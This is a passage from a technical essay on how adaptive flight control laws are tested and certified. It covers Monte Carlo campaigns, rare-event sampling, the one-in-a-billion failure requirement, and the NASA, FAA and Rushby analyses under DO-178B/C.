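A requirement on the car's second gear is a cleaner test because the rules fixed the form of the inputs. Random search found violations after 74 simulations on average, which suggests a little over 1 per cent of inputs violate the requirement. Part-X found violations in all ten runs, after about 67 simulations on average, but reported zero for both limits. The competition reports publish these limits without analysing them in depth.

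The error probably comes from the statistical model. If robustness drops sharply in a small region between simulated points, a smooth model can miss the drop while its estimated uncertainty there remains low. Even a correct limit would describe a fraction of the chosen input range, and a rare gust may count as much as a common one in that fraction. To calculate the probability of failure in service, an engineer would also need to know how often each input occurs.

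## Random simulation campaigns and the one-in-a-billion requirement

A random simulation campaign estimates how often a control law would fail in service, which a guided search cannot do. Engineers give each uncertain quantity a probability distribution, draw a value from each, simulate the flight, and repeat thousands of times. Because the runs are independent, engineers can use the number of failures to calculate a limit on the failure probability.

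### Setting up a campaign

NASA has published detailed accounts of this work for launch vehicles. Hanson and Beard (2010), in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, describe the method for Ares I, a rocket that was to carry the Orion spacecraft. Each random variation of a parameter, wind or starting condition is a dispersion. Before choosing any dispersions, they sort the uncertain quantities by when their values become known:

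- Engine performance and component weights differ between rockets, but engineers measure most of them before a particular rocket flies.
- Engineers know most of the wind and the propellant temperature on launch day, in time to postpone the launch.
- Some quantities remain unknown during the flight, such as changes in the wind after the last measurement.

Only the quantities that remain unknown vary from run to run. To cover the differences between rockets, engineers define a few fixed models, such as a heavy, slow rocket and a light, fast one, and plan a trajectory for each. They combine these models with challenging weather and run a separate set of simulations for each combination.

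Mixing all cases into one campaign could hide a bad one. Suppose one rocket in ten is heavy, a heavy rocket misses its orbit in 1 per cent of flights, and the others always succeed. The failure rate in a mixed campaign would be 0.1 per cent, which meets a limit of 0.135 per cent, but anyone aboard a heavy rocket would face a risk of 1 per cent.

Aerodynamic coefficients don't fit neatly into this scheme, because each has a true value that hardly changes between flights but that nobody knows exactly. Hanson and Beard still vary the ones that mainly affect flight control, since their combined effects are very nonlinear, and recommend testing them individually as well. If one run in a thousand fails because of an extreme pitching-moment coefficient, there may be a one-in-a-thousand chance that nearly every flight will fail.

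Each run simulates a trajectory with one set of random values and records results such as the highest acceleration and the largest attitude error. The Ares I campaign had hundreds of outputs of interest. Hanson and Hall's *Learning About Ares I from Monte Carlo Simulation* reports that these outputs supplied data for the design of both the rocket and Orion. Engineers compare the outputs with requirements of the form "the vehicle meets this limit in at least 99.865 per cent of cases, with 90 per cent confidence". In a normal distribution, 99.865 per cent of values lie below the mean plus three standard deviations.

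### How many runs are enough

Let $p$ be the probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the probability of no failures in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$. The 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes a clean result only 5 per cent likely:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is $-3.0$. A thousand runs without a failure therefore give an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent.

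Demonstrating 95 per cent success with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 runs without a failure. The number of runs, $N$, must be large enough that $0.95^N$ is at most 0.05, and $0.95^N$ is 0.051 for 58 runs and 0.0485 for 59. Demonstrating 99.865 per cent success with 90 per cent confidence takes 1,705 runs without a failure, because $0.99865^N$ must be at most 0.1.

The confidence level limits the chance that a design that fails too often would pass the test, but it does not give the probability that the design is good. Hanson and Beard call the risk of accepting a bad design the consumer risk, and NASA usually limits it to 10 per cent. The risk of rejecting a good design is the producer risk, which can be large if the test allows no failures. The table shows plans for the 99.865 per cent requirement with a 10 per cent consumer risk. The last column is calculated for a design that fails in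 0.05 per cent of flights, well below the limit of 0.135 per cent.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that the good design passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,705 | 43% |
| 1 | 2,880 | 58% |
| 2 | 3,941 | 68% |
| 10 | 11,410 | 97% |

Engineers have to choose the plan before they see the results. Suppose a team runs 1,705 simulations, finds one failure, and continues to 2,880, hoping to find no more. Each plan alone has a consumer risk of 10 per cent, but combining them this way raises the risk to about 15 per cent.

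The same arithmetic gives design limits. With 90 per cent confidence, at least 99.865 per cent of flights will stay below the highest acceleration found in 1,705 runs, whatever the shape of the distribution. For a requirement such as one failure in a million, Hanson and Beard suggest fitting a curve to the results and extrapolating, but they warn that the estimate will be very uncertain.

### The requirement for catastrophic failures

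Civil aviation requires far smaller probabilities. The current guidance for transport aeroplanes is the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Failure conditions that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane, are classed as catastrophic and must be "extremely improbable", which in numbers means an average probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour or less. The limits for less severe conditions are on the order of $10^{-7}$ for hazardous ones and $10^{-5}$ for major ones.

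The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the one-in-a-billion requirement to an overall objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each can contribute at most one accident in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. At a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, one such condition would cause an expected 0.09 accidents over the life of the fleet.

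Demonstrating a rate of no more than one failure per billion flight hours by direct testing, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for some 340,000 years, and a design change after a failure would restart the count. In simulation, 10,000 processors each running 100 times faster than real time would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. A test of this length is therefore no longer beyond available computing power, but its result would describe the simulated aircraft and may not hold for the real one.

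### Why testing cannot measure such rates for software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether any statistical method could avoid this much testing. Software does not wear out, so its faults are present from the start. Its inputs vary unpredictably, however, so the moments when those faults cause errors are random. If each input causes an error with a constant probability $p$ and the program receives $K$ inputs an hour, the probability of at least one error in $t$ hours is

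$$1-(1-p)^{Kt}.$$

A program that just meets a target failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a 10-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

Another approach is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied it to data on six programs. By extrapolation, one program would reach the target after 23 bug fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if the trend continued perfectly.

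Engineers could also have three teams write separate versions of the program and use the majority result for each output. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in $10^{12}$ executions. But people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and coincident errors were much more common than independence would predict. Confirming that such errors are rare enough would require measuring a probability as small as the original failure probability.

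Some software is easier to test than a flight controller. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.3 years, but a flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

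This argument rules out measurement but not proof. Butler and Finelli note that the choice between redundant programs and formal verification at these reliability levels must rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. But a proof also depends on assumptions, and nobody can measure to one part in a billion how likely they are to be wrong.

### Failure rates for hardware and development rigour for software

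Engineers can reach $10^{-9}$ for hardware by combining larger failure rates that they can measure. Suppose each of two flight computers breaks down once in 100,000 hours, and their breakdowns are independent. The probability that both fail during the same one-hour flight is $10^{-10}$. If a broken backup can go unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours, however, it is already broken on about 0.5 per cent of flights, and the probability of losing both computers rises to $5\times10^{-8}$ per hour. The circular therefore asks manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures or keep them as short as possible.

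It is reasonable to assume that two computers with separate housings and power supplies fail independently, but if both run the same program on the same inputs, a design error will affect them at the same moment. The circular distinguishes component failures from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. It recommends development assurance for complex functions, where exhaustive testing may be impossible. This is planned work to find and correct errors, such as validating the requirements and verifying the design against them, and it becomes more rigorous as the possible effects become more severe. The accepted guidelines for software include DO-178C, but following them does not produce a failure rate.

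A one-in-a-billion figure is also not enough by itself for hardware. The design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, and the FAA generally considers a purely numerical analysis insufficient to show that something is extremely improbable.

Under these definitions, an adaptive law that becomes unstable after an unusual sequence of gusts would probably count as a design error, because every component still works and the code may match its specification. A second channel running the same law on the same sensor readings would also become unstable, so this kind of redundancy would offer little protection.

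### Importance sampling

A campaign can estimate small probabilities with far fewer runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often and correcting for it afterwards. This is importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the real probability density of the random inputs and $q(x)$ is the density that the campaign uses, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise.

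Suppose gust strength follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the aircraft fails when the gust exceeds 5. The failure probability is $2.9\times10^{-7}$, so ten million ordinary runs would produce about three failures. If the gusts are instead drawn from a bell curve centred on 5, about half the runs fail. A gust of exactly 5 gets a weight of $3.7\times10^{-6}$, because the shifted curve produces such gusts about 270,000 times as often as the real one. With 1,000 runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 7.5 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 600 million runs for the same accuracy.

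This works because the example has one known kind of failure. Suppose the aircraft also fails when the gust is below $-4.9$, which raises the true probability to $7.7\times10^{-7}$. The shifted curve almost never produces such gusts, so the estimate still settles near $2.9\times10^{-7}$, less than 40 per cent of the true value. The estimated standard error is still about 7.5 per cent, so the engineer would see no sign of the problem in the results.

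### Subset simulation

Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. With gusts above 5 as the failure again, and 1,000 runs at each level, it works as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 random gusts and keep the strongest 100. They all exceed about 1.28.
2. Make small random changes to these gusts, rejecting any that fall below 1.28, until there are 1,000 gusts above that level. The acceptance rule also keeps them in the right proportions for the original bell curve.
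3. Keep the strongest 100 again, which now exceed about 2.33, and repeat. The next levels are about 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75.
4. Of the last 1,000 gusts, all above 4.75, about 290 exceed 5. The estimate is $0.1^6\times0.29 = 2.9\times10^{-7}$.

This takes about 7,000 runs. On a real flight, the program would rank the runs by a safety margin, such as the robustness value, instead of by gust strength. The number of levels grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, according to *SCARCE* (2026), so an event of probability $10^{-9}$ needs about nine levels.

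Because each new run is a modified copy of an earlier one, the runs are not independent. Too few samples at a level can make the estimate very inaccurate (*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, 2025). The surviving runs may also all come from one kind of failure, while another, perhaps more important, disappears at an early level. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, address this by keeping samples in several directions at each level, and they test the method on numerical examples.

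### Results on aircraft problems

Importance sampling is an established technique in aircraft collision avoidance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reviews how engineers generate more of the encounters that are likely to end in a near mid-air collision, then reweight the results. They often choose the sampling distribution with the cross-entropy method, which simulates a batch of encounters, fits a new distribution to the most dangerous ones, and repeats.

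Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, tested such methods on a version of the F-16 ground-collision benchmark. The aircraft starts in a dive at 950 feet, and its roll and pitch sensors drift at random, which gives 202 random inputs. A run fails if the aircraft hits the ground or stalls. Ordinary sampling gave an estimated failure probability of $6.1\times10^{-4}$.

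Estimates that used a standard mixture of bell curves were at least 99.8 per cent too low on average. The fitted sampling distributions produced only stalls and missed the ground collisions. The new method restricts the shape of each bell curve, which leaves fewer numbers to fit. It found both kinds of failure, but its best average estimate, from about 69,000 runs, was still 49 per cent too low. Ordinary random sampling would have done better on this problem, with a standard error of about 15 per cent for the same number of runs. The new method did much better on two simpler test systems, with average errors below 5 per cent.

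Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) had earlier obtained better results on the same aircraft in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. They trained networks to choose the distribution of each disturbance based on the aircraft's current state. The networks learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed the recovery. The failure probability was $6.6\times10^{-5}$, and with 50,000 runs the average error in the estimate was 9 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for ordinary sampling.

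Both studies could check their estimates only because the failures were fairly common. Delecki and colleagues used ten million ordinary runs as the reference. A reference of similar quality for a probability of $10^{-9}$ would need several hundred billion runs. Without such a reference, an engineer might not discover that the method had missed a kind of failure, as the standard methods did on the F-16.

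### Errors that more runs cannot remove

Rare-event methods can calculate a probability near $10^{-9}$ with little computation, but the answer then depends on the far ends of the assumed distributions, where there is hardly any data. If failure requires a gust of six standard deviations, the failure probability is about $10^{-9}$. If the true standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than assumed, the probability is 25 times higher. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Hanson and Beard describe a large campaign with badly modelled uncertainties as "just playing with incorrect statistics".

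A mistake in the model also appears in every run, as the assumed linear effect of sideslip did in all two million F/A-18 simulations. Flight tests can reveal such mistakes, as they did for the helicopter's yaw margin, but they cover far fewer hours.

The formula $3/N$ also requires independent runs. Suppose a campaign draws 100 sets of aerodynamic coefficients, simulates 100 different gust histories with each, and finds no failures. If the coefficients alone determine whether the aircraft is safe, the campaign has tested only 100 independent cases, so the upper limit on the share of unsafe coefficient sets is 3 per cent, not the 0.03 per cent obtained by counting all 10,000 runs.

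The opposite mistake is to treat shared errors as independent. According to *Characterizing Epistemic Uncertainty for Launch Vehicle Designs*, standard Monte Carlo methods significantly underestimate the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. This can happen when a simulation independently varies 100 similar component failure rates, each uncertain by 50 per cent. The errors mostly cancel, so the total seems uncertain by only 5 per cent. But if all the rates come from the same flawed source, the total is as uncertain as each rate.

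### Failure rates that depend on flight history

In their formula, Butler and Finelli assume that the probability of an error per input stays constant. They remark that if this probability changed over time, engineers would have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, starting each test from a random state typical of that point. Learning control laws have this problem because their parameters change during flight.

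In the earlier drift example, the loop became unstable after about 1.8 hours. A million simulated one-hour flights with the same disturbance, all starting with a gain of zero, would produce no failures and give an upper limit of three in a million on the failure probability. But a two-hour flight under the same conditions would always fail.

Each sample must therefore cover the whole period over which the controller learns. If the controller returns to fixed starting values before each takeoff, that period is one flight. If it keeps what it has learned, the period is the aircraft's operating life, or the time between resets. For a life of 60,000 hours, a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour gives a failure probability of $6\times10^{-5}$ per life, so the campaign needs about 50,000 simulated lives without a failure. The total is still 3 billion hours, but the campaign must simulate each life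 in order, because pooling short flights would leave out the accumulated learning.

A controller can also meet the numerical limit on average while its risk rises. If it never fails in its first 59,000 hours and then fails at a rate of $6\times10^{-8}$ per hour in its last 1,000, its average over its whole life is $10^{-9}$ per hour, but passengers in those last 1,000 hours face 60 times the average risk.

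Importance sampling also becomes harder, because each run's weight is a product with one factor for each random input. A two-hour flight with one random gust per second has 7,200 factors. If each factor typically differs from 1 by 10 per cent, the weights typically vary by a factor of about 5,000 in either direction, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

An alternative that takes less computation is to simulate short flights whose starting parameters come from a stated distribution. Engineers then have to justify that distribution, for example with long simulations or with values recorded from aircraft in service. It has to be a joint distribution, because drawing each parameter separately from its permitted range would include combinations that learning never produces and could make the ones that follow a long, quiet cruise far too rare. Changing the learning law changes the distribution,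 so engineers have to establish it again.

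## What the NASA and FAA studies of certification found

Before a manufacturer could put an adaptive control law on an airliner, the FAA would have to accept the flight software, however well the law performed in simulation. The usual way to gain acceptance is to follow DO-178C, a standard from the industry association RTCA. From 2008 onwards, NASA staff and contractors studied how an adaptive controller would fare under this standard and its predecessor, DO-178B.

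Their studies are expert analyses of rules and examples, and none of them sought certification for a controller.

### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C sets more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, and Level D software has 26. Engineers use the requirements for the whole system to write high-level requirements for the software. They refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, write the source code, and compile it into the object code that the computer runs. At each step they check that everything required is present and that they have added nothing else.

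Engineers derive each test from a requirement and work out the correct result before running it. They then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised. Code that no test reached may indicate a missing requirement or an unintended function.

If the pilot commands nothing ($r = 0$) and the nose is rising at 4 degrees per second ($q = 4$), the pitch law $\delta = gr - kq$ with a fixed gain $k$ of 0.5 gives a correct elevator command of −2 degrees. If $k$ is adaptive, the correct command changes with it, reaching −8 degrees when $k$ is 2. A tester can set $k$ to any value and check the arithmetic, but this does not establish whether the controller should have learned that value.

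Structural coverage is even less informative here. The law and its adaptation take about two lines of code with no branches, so a single pass executes all of them. In the earlier drift example, with a computer updating 100 times a second, tests would reach full coverage in the first hundredth of a second, but the loop would become unstable only after those lines had run 640,000 times.

### Jacklin's list of difficult items

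Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, condensed DO-178B into 25 items and marked six as harder for adaptive systems:

- the software performance requirements
- the software requirements, including those derived during design
- the verification plan
- the test cases and procedures
- the plan that tells the FAA how the manufacturer intends to comply
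- the life cycle data, which record how the software was developed

Jacklin, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, rated the other 19 no harder, including source code, tool qualification and configuration management. These ratings are one expert's judgement.

Much of the difficulty comes from adaptive laws having no accepted equivalent to the gain and phase margins that designers of conventional laws can aim for. Without a number to meet, engineers cannot write a test with a clear pass mark.

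Engineers' working habits add to the problem. They often try one fix after another in simulation, document the version that works, and lose the record of what failed. Under DO-178B, they should define the tests before they write the code, and finding an adaptation gain by trial and error does not fit that sequence.

Redundancy is also awkward to apply to adaptive controllers. DO-178B favours two programs that calculate the same answer by different methods, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. But two different adaptive controllers could bring the aircraft to the same final state along different paths, and their commands would disagree on the way even if both were working properly.

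Jacklin doubted that Lyapunov proofs would ever provide enough assurance for certification. One reason is that they do not show how fast the controller learns, which is why the two flights in the scalar example could differ so much. Another is that few engineers or FAA officials can follow them. Jacklin also argued that a proof no longer holds if damage changes the aircraft's coefficients. This is true of the linear proof in the paper, which uses a known matrix, but the standard adaptive proof covers every constant value of the unknown coefficients. Its weaknesses are its other assumptions, such as a known control direction and no delay.

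Jacklin expected high-fidelity simulation to provide more of the evidence for certification, but the number of combinations to test limits it too. Testing every combination of three quantities with five values each takes 125 runs (the paper gives 243, which is $3^5$ instead of $5^3$). Ten such quantities would take almost ten million.

A manufacturer might also have less to certify if the pilot switches the adaptive function on, because the FAA might then treat it as a pilot aid in a lower safety category. Jacklin cited as a precedent the wings-level button on Cirrus light aircraft, which can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. The button was certified as part of the autopilot, though it is not an adaptive controller.

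Ten years later, Nguyen's *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (2018) listed the same main gaps as Jacklin, with DO-178C in place of DO-178B. No adaptive flight control software had yet been certified for commercial airspace. In 2009, NASA had defined initial measures of stability margin, transient response, steady-state error and control limits, but these still needed validation in simulation and flight. Nguyen advised using as few adaptive parameters as possible and removing sources of randomness, such as random starting weights.

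### The FAA study and its example controller

The FAA commissioned a broader study through an agreement with NASA. NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed adaptive methods in the first phase, and Honeywell analysed the certification rules in the second. Honeywell's part appeared as *Final report, regulatory considerations for adaptive systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj, 2013), and the combined report followed in 2016.

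Wilkinson and colleagues at Honeywell found that adaptive systems differ too much to assess as a group, so they chose one example, a flight controller that estimates its parameters on board by comparing the aircraft's response with an expected response. The controller keeps a fixed configuration until a trigger, for example from the pilot or a fault-detection system, puts the new values into effect. The team left out gain schedules because ordinary methods can verify them, and self-modifying programs because they seemed too hard to model.

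The example existed only as a block diagram, so the team could not test any code. They required its learned parameters to stay within ranges that guarantee stability and controllability, and its tracking error to settle close to zero. They then went through the objectives of DO-178C and asked what made each one difficult. Their answers only partly overlap with Jacklin's.

| Item | Jacklin | Wilkinson and colleagues |
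|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | Harder | Harder, because stability may be lost as engineers break requirements into smaller ones |
| Test cases and procedures | Harder | Harder, because the correct result depends on what the controller has learned |
| Tracing code to requirements | No harder | Harder, because a trace may not capture the complete behaviour |
| Source code | No harder | Harder to develop and review |
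| Tool qualification | No harder | Harder for tools that generate adaptive code or simulate all its behaviour |
| Structural coverage | Not listed | Cannot measure how many learned states the tests have covered |
| Coding standards | No harder | Possibly no harder |

Some of this disagreement probably arises because the studies addressed different questions. Jacklin's list covers whether a manufacturer can provide each item, and a manufacturer can certainly provide source code or a trace. Wilkinson and colleagues asked whether the item would still serve its purpose. They ran out of resources before finishing their table, so some objectives have no verdict.

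### Moving the burden to the system

DO-178C checks that code meets its requirements, and it assumes that those requirements are correct and complete. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore concluded that engineers must build the safety of an adaptive system into its system-level requirements before software development starts. They proposed five objectives at this level.

| Objective | Suggested measures |
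|---|---|
| Show during development that the adaptation is stable and converges | Lyapunov proofs, with stated assumptions and limits on the learned parameters |
| Keep it stable and convergent in flight | Limits on inputs and parameters, and monitors with a recovery action |
| Let it control the aircraft only when appropriate | Criteria for engaging and disengaging |
| Avoid dangerous jumps at those moments | A gradual change between controllers, and learning before the adaptive one takes over |
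| Prevent adaptation to noise and drift away from a good solution | A dead band on the inputs, and learning only when the signals vary enough |

In the drift example, suppose a dead band stops the gain from rising whenever $|x|$ is below 0.05. With a constant disturbance of 0.1, $x$ is close to $0.1/(k-2)$, so the drift stops at a gain of 4, far below the unstable value of 14.5. But a disturbance above about 0.63 would still push the gain past 14.5 before the dead band took effect, so the engineer must also set and justify a limit on persistent disturbances.

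The range limits on parameters are harder to justify because the proof must cover parameters that change over time as well as fixed ones. The Markus and Yamabe example showed that a system can be stable at every fixed parameter value and still become unstable when the parameters vary.

The NASA phase had also found that it may be impossible to set such ranges, or provide a backup to return to, for a controller that directly reconfigures itself after a large change. Approval would then rest entirely on analysis done before the system entered service. Such controllers offer the greatest benefit after serious damage, but the Honeywell team's approach suits them least.

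The study cited L1 adaptive control as a design with proven stability. The L1 controller for NASA's Generic Transport Model had an oscillation on its first flight, which is a reason to treat that example with some caution.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommended three steps for certification. A safety assessment would first produce a structured safety case, system design would then turn that case into requirements, and software development would follow under DO-178C. Analysis, simulation and formal proof would replace some of the testing. They thought this approach needed no major change to the regulations.

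However, two of the techniques the approach needs did not exist. Testers of ordinary software divide inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program handles alike, and test a few values from each. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted a similar division of the learned states and a way to measure how completely the tests cover them. The program's code is of little use for either task. With the 0.1-second delay from the drift example, a gain of 14 is stable and a gain of 15 is not, but both run the same instructions. The classes would have to depend on how the closed loop behaves, including how fast the gain is changing. The study recommended trying the whole approach on a real adaptive controller, up to and including flight test.

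*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a second NASA-funded study, covered more kinds of algorithm. Researchers from Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies surveyed adaptive control and artificial intelligence for civil aviation, sorted the methods into categories and identified the certification gaps for each. Like the Honeywell team, they saw the need to verify all behaviour before operation as the basic obstacle. In a conference paper on unmanned aircraft, Bhattacharyya and colleagues proposed mitigation strategies, but said only that these might make it possible to overcome the difficulties.

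### Rushby's case for arguing about safety directly

John Rushby of SRI International had a more fundamental objection to using DO-178B for adaptive systems. Engineers ordinarily look for hazards in a description of the system, then use DO-178B to make sure that the code matches the description exactly. *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) describes the standard as being about correctness, not safety. An exact match is impossible if the designers deliberately leave some behaviour for the controller to learn. Rushby proposed instead analysing whether the implementation preserves safety.

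The result would be a safety case, a document containing claims about the system, evidence for them, and the argument connecting the two. For an adaptive pitch controller, one claim might be that the pitch rate stays below 20 degrees per second whatever gain the controller has learned. The evidence might be a Lyapunov bound, and the argument would have to include the bound's assumption that the elevator works. Independent assessors then judge the case. British rules for air traffic software and defence systems already used this approach.

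Rushby acknowledged that standards work well in conservative fields, because they collect the lessons of earlier systems. They are less useful where new designs appear faster than experience can accumulate. But a safety case can be wrong, and a large one is hard to check. Rushby mentioned that John Knight of the University of Virginia had found flaws in several, and granted that DO-178B at least sets a minimum standard. Jacklin similarly worried that a safety case that follows every best practice may not prove the system safe.

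Rushby proposed having a computer check the logic of the argument. The demonstration used a February 2005 incident in which an Airbus A340 lost power from two engines because the fuel system had let certain tanks run critically low. The software had given control of a data bus to the fuel computer it rated healthiest, but that computer could not send data on it. The backups stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed.

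Rushby modelled one part of this design, a pair of computers that check each other. The solver could verify the safety argument only once it included three assumptions, including that two faulty computers never produce the same output. That assumption would be doubtful for two computers running the same adaptive law, because both could drift in the same way. The example involved no learning, and Rushby left a more explicitly adaptive one for later work.

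In a later talk, *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby questioned whether damage is a good reason to use adaptive control at all. Certification would need assumptions about the damage, and these are almost impossible to state. For example, part of a surface may have come off cleanly or may still be attached and flapping. Rushby thought the manufacturer might as well certify the controller for an undamaged aircraft.

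The alternative is to keep the adaptive controller switched off until something breaks. Rushby considered an automatic switch impossible to certify and expected that pilots would never use a manual one. If one flight in ten million needs the adaptive mode, the automatic switch must leave it off on the other 9,999,999. The switch must also work when real readings look implausible. In May 1997, the displays of an American Airlines A300 reset while the crew was recovering from an upset, because the software treated a real roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible.

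This is a serious disagreement with the FAA study, whose example depends on such a trigger. Rushby preferred to use adaptation for better trim and fewer gain schedules, with a simple certified controller ready to take over. An aircraft may have as many as 30 schedules, each needing certification, so having fewer could be worthwhile even if the aircraft is never damaged.

### Whether the existing objectives are enough

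Some developers of airborne software think the problem is exaggerated. Jacklin cites a 2005 presentation by Santhanam for the view that ordinary methods can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B.

For the code alone, this view is largely right. Suppose a low-level requirement is that the computer add $0.01\,\gamma q e$ to $k$ every 0.01 seconds. Engineers can trace this requirement, test it with chosen values of $k$, $q$ and $e$, and cover every line of code. The program is deterministic. In the drift example, it would follow the requirement exactly and raise the gain until the loop became unstable. The mistake would be in the requirement, and perfect compliance at the software level would not reveal it.

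Wilkinson and colleagues came close to this position by keeping the regulatory framework and concentrating on system requirements, although they considered DO-178B inadequate without the additions in DO-178C. Jacklin's more practical reply was that a manufacturer can always write the required plans, but DO-178B doesn't provide a way to measure whether they are good enough. The FAA and the engineers it authorises to review software decide that, and they have no approved adaptive controller to compare with.

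The studies agree that requirements are the main obstacle, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent. NASA employees or NASA-funded researchers wrote all of them, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite Jacklin when explaining the testing difficulties. The FAA study also carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

### From a proved control law to proved code

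A sound stability proof covers only the equations, and a programmer can still make mistakes when turning them into code. Eric Feron, Mardavij Roozbehani and colleagues developed ways to write Lyapunov certificates into the program as annotations that a tool can check line by line.

Suppose a controller keeps two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in memory. With no input, each step should rotate them by 45 degrees and shrink them by 10 per cent. The code needs a temporary variable $t$:

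1. $t = 0.636\,(x_1 - x_2)$
2. $x_2 = 0.636\,(x_1 + x_2)$
3. $x_1 = t$

The Lyapunov function is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. The annotations state that it is at most 1 before the first line and at most 0.81 after the last line. A tool can confirm this from the three assignments. Separate limits on $x_1$ and $x_2$ would not work, because if both can reach 1, the second line can produce 1.27.

If the programmer leaves out $t$ and stores the first result directly in $x_1$, the second line uses the new $x_1$ instead of the old one, and the sum of squares can reach 0.83. The tool then rejects the annotation. The program would still be stable with no input, so a short simulation might easily miss the error.

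An adaptive law needs more care. Its Lyapunov function contains the aircraft's state and the unknown constant $k^*$, neither of which is a variable in the program, so the annotations must include them as mathematical quantities. Time steps also spoil the exact cancellation in the proof. If the scalar example advances in steps of $h$ seconds by Euler's method, the Lyapunov function decreases only when

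$$h\bigl[(a-k)^2 + \gamma x^2\bigr] < 6.$$

With $h = 0.01$ and $k = a$, this holds for $|x|$ up to 7.7 when the adaptation gain is 10, but only up to 0.24 when the gain is 10,000. The original proof has no such limit, so Wilkinson and colleagues recommended discrete-time models for digital controllers.

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows manufacturers to meet some verification objectives by proof. The method must be sound, meaning it never confirms a false property, and the manufacturer must justify every assumption. A proof about the source code counts for the object code only if the manufacturer shows that compilation preserves the property. The manufacturer must still do some testing on the real computer. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the available tools were still weak at relating object code to requirements and at proving the longest time a program could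 take to run.

The labor required has also limited the use of formal verification. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models can now write machine-checkable proofs, which should reduce this labor. Trying to prove that a program never produces an undefined value could reveal faults like the unchecked exponential in NASA's learning controller.

Making proofs easier to produce will probably help most with the large amount of code around the control law. The law itself is short, and proving that the code implements it correctly would not verify the assumptions about the aircraft.

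### Learning in service under the newer AI guidance

Aviation authorities have since turned to machine learning more generally. Their first certification efforts have focused on models that stop learning before they enter service, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give perception in poor visibility and predicting good flight paths as typical uses. Neither use requires the network to replace the basic control law.

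The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which is fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation, and calls for an incremental approach. The European regulator, EASA, issued guidance that year for machine learning that assists people or works with them. It covers models trained before approval but excludes learning in operation. ARP6983/ED-324, a standard that SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been developing together, also starts with models trained offline.

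A fixed neural controller could eventually benefit from this work, although flight control is among the most demanding applications. The manufacturer of a controller that learns in flight would still have to negotiate special terms, which the FAA records in an issue paper and EASA in a certification review item. The manufacturer could instead retrain a frozen model on the ground and seek approval for each new version, but this would not help an aircraft with a few seconds to adapt after losing part of its tail.

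## DARPA's Assured Autonomy program and monitoring in operation

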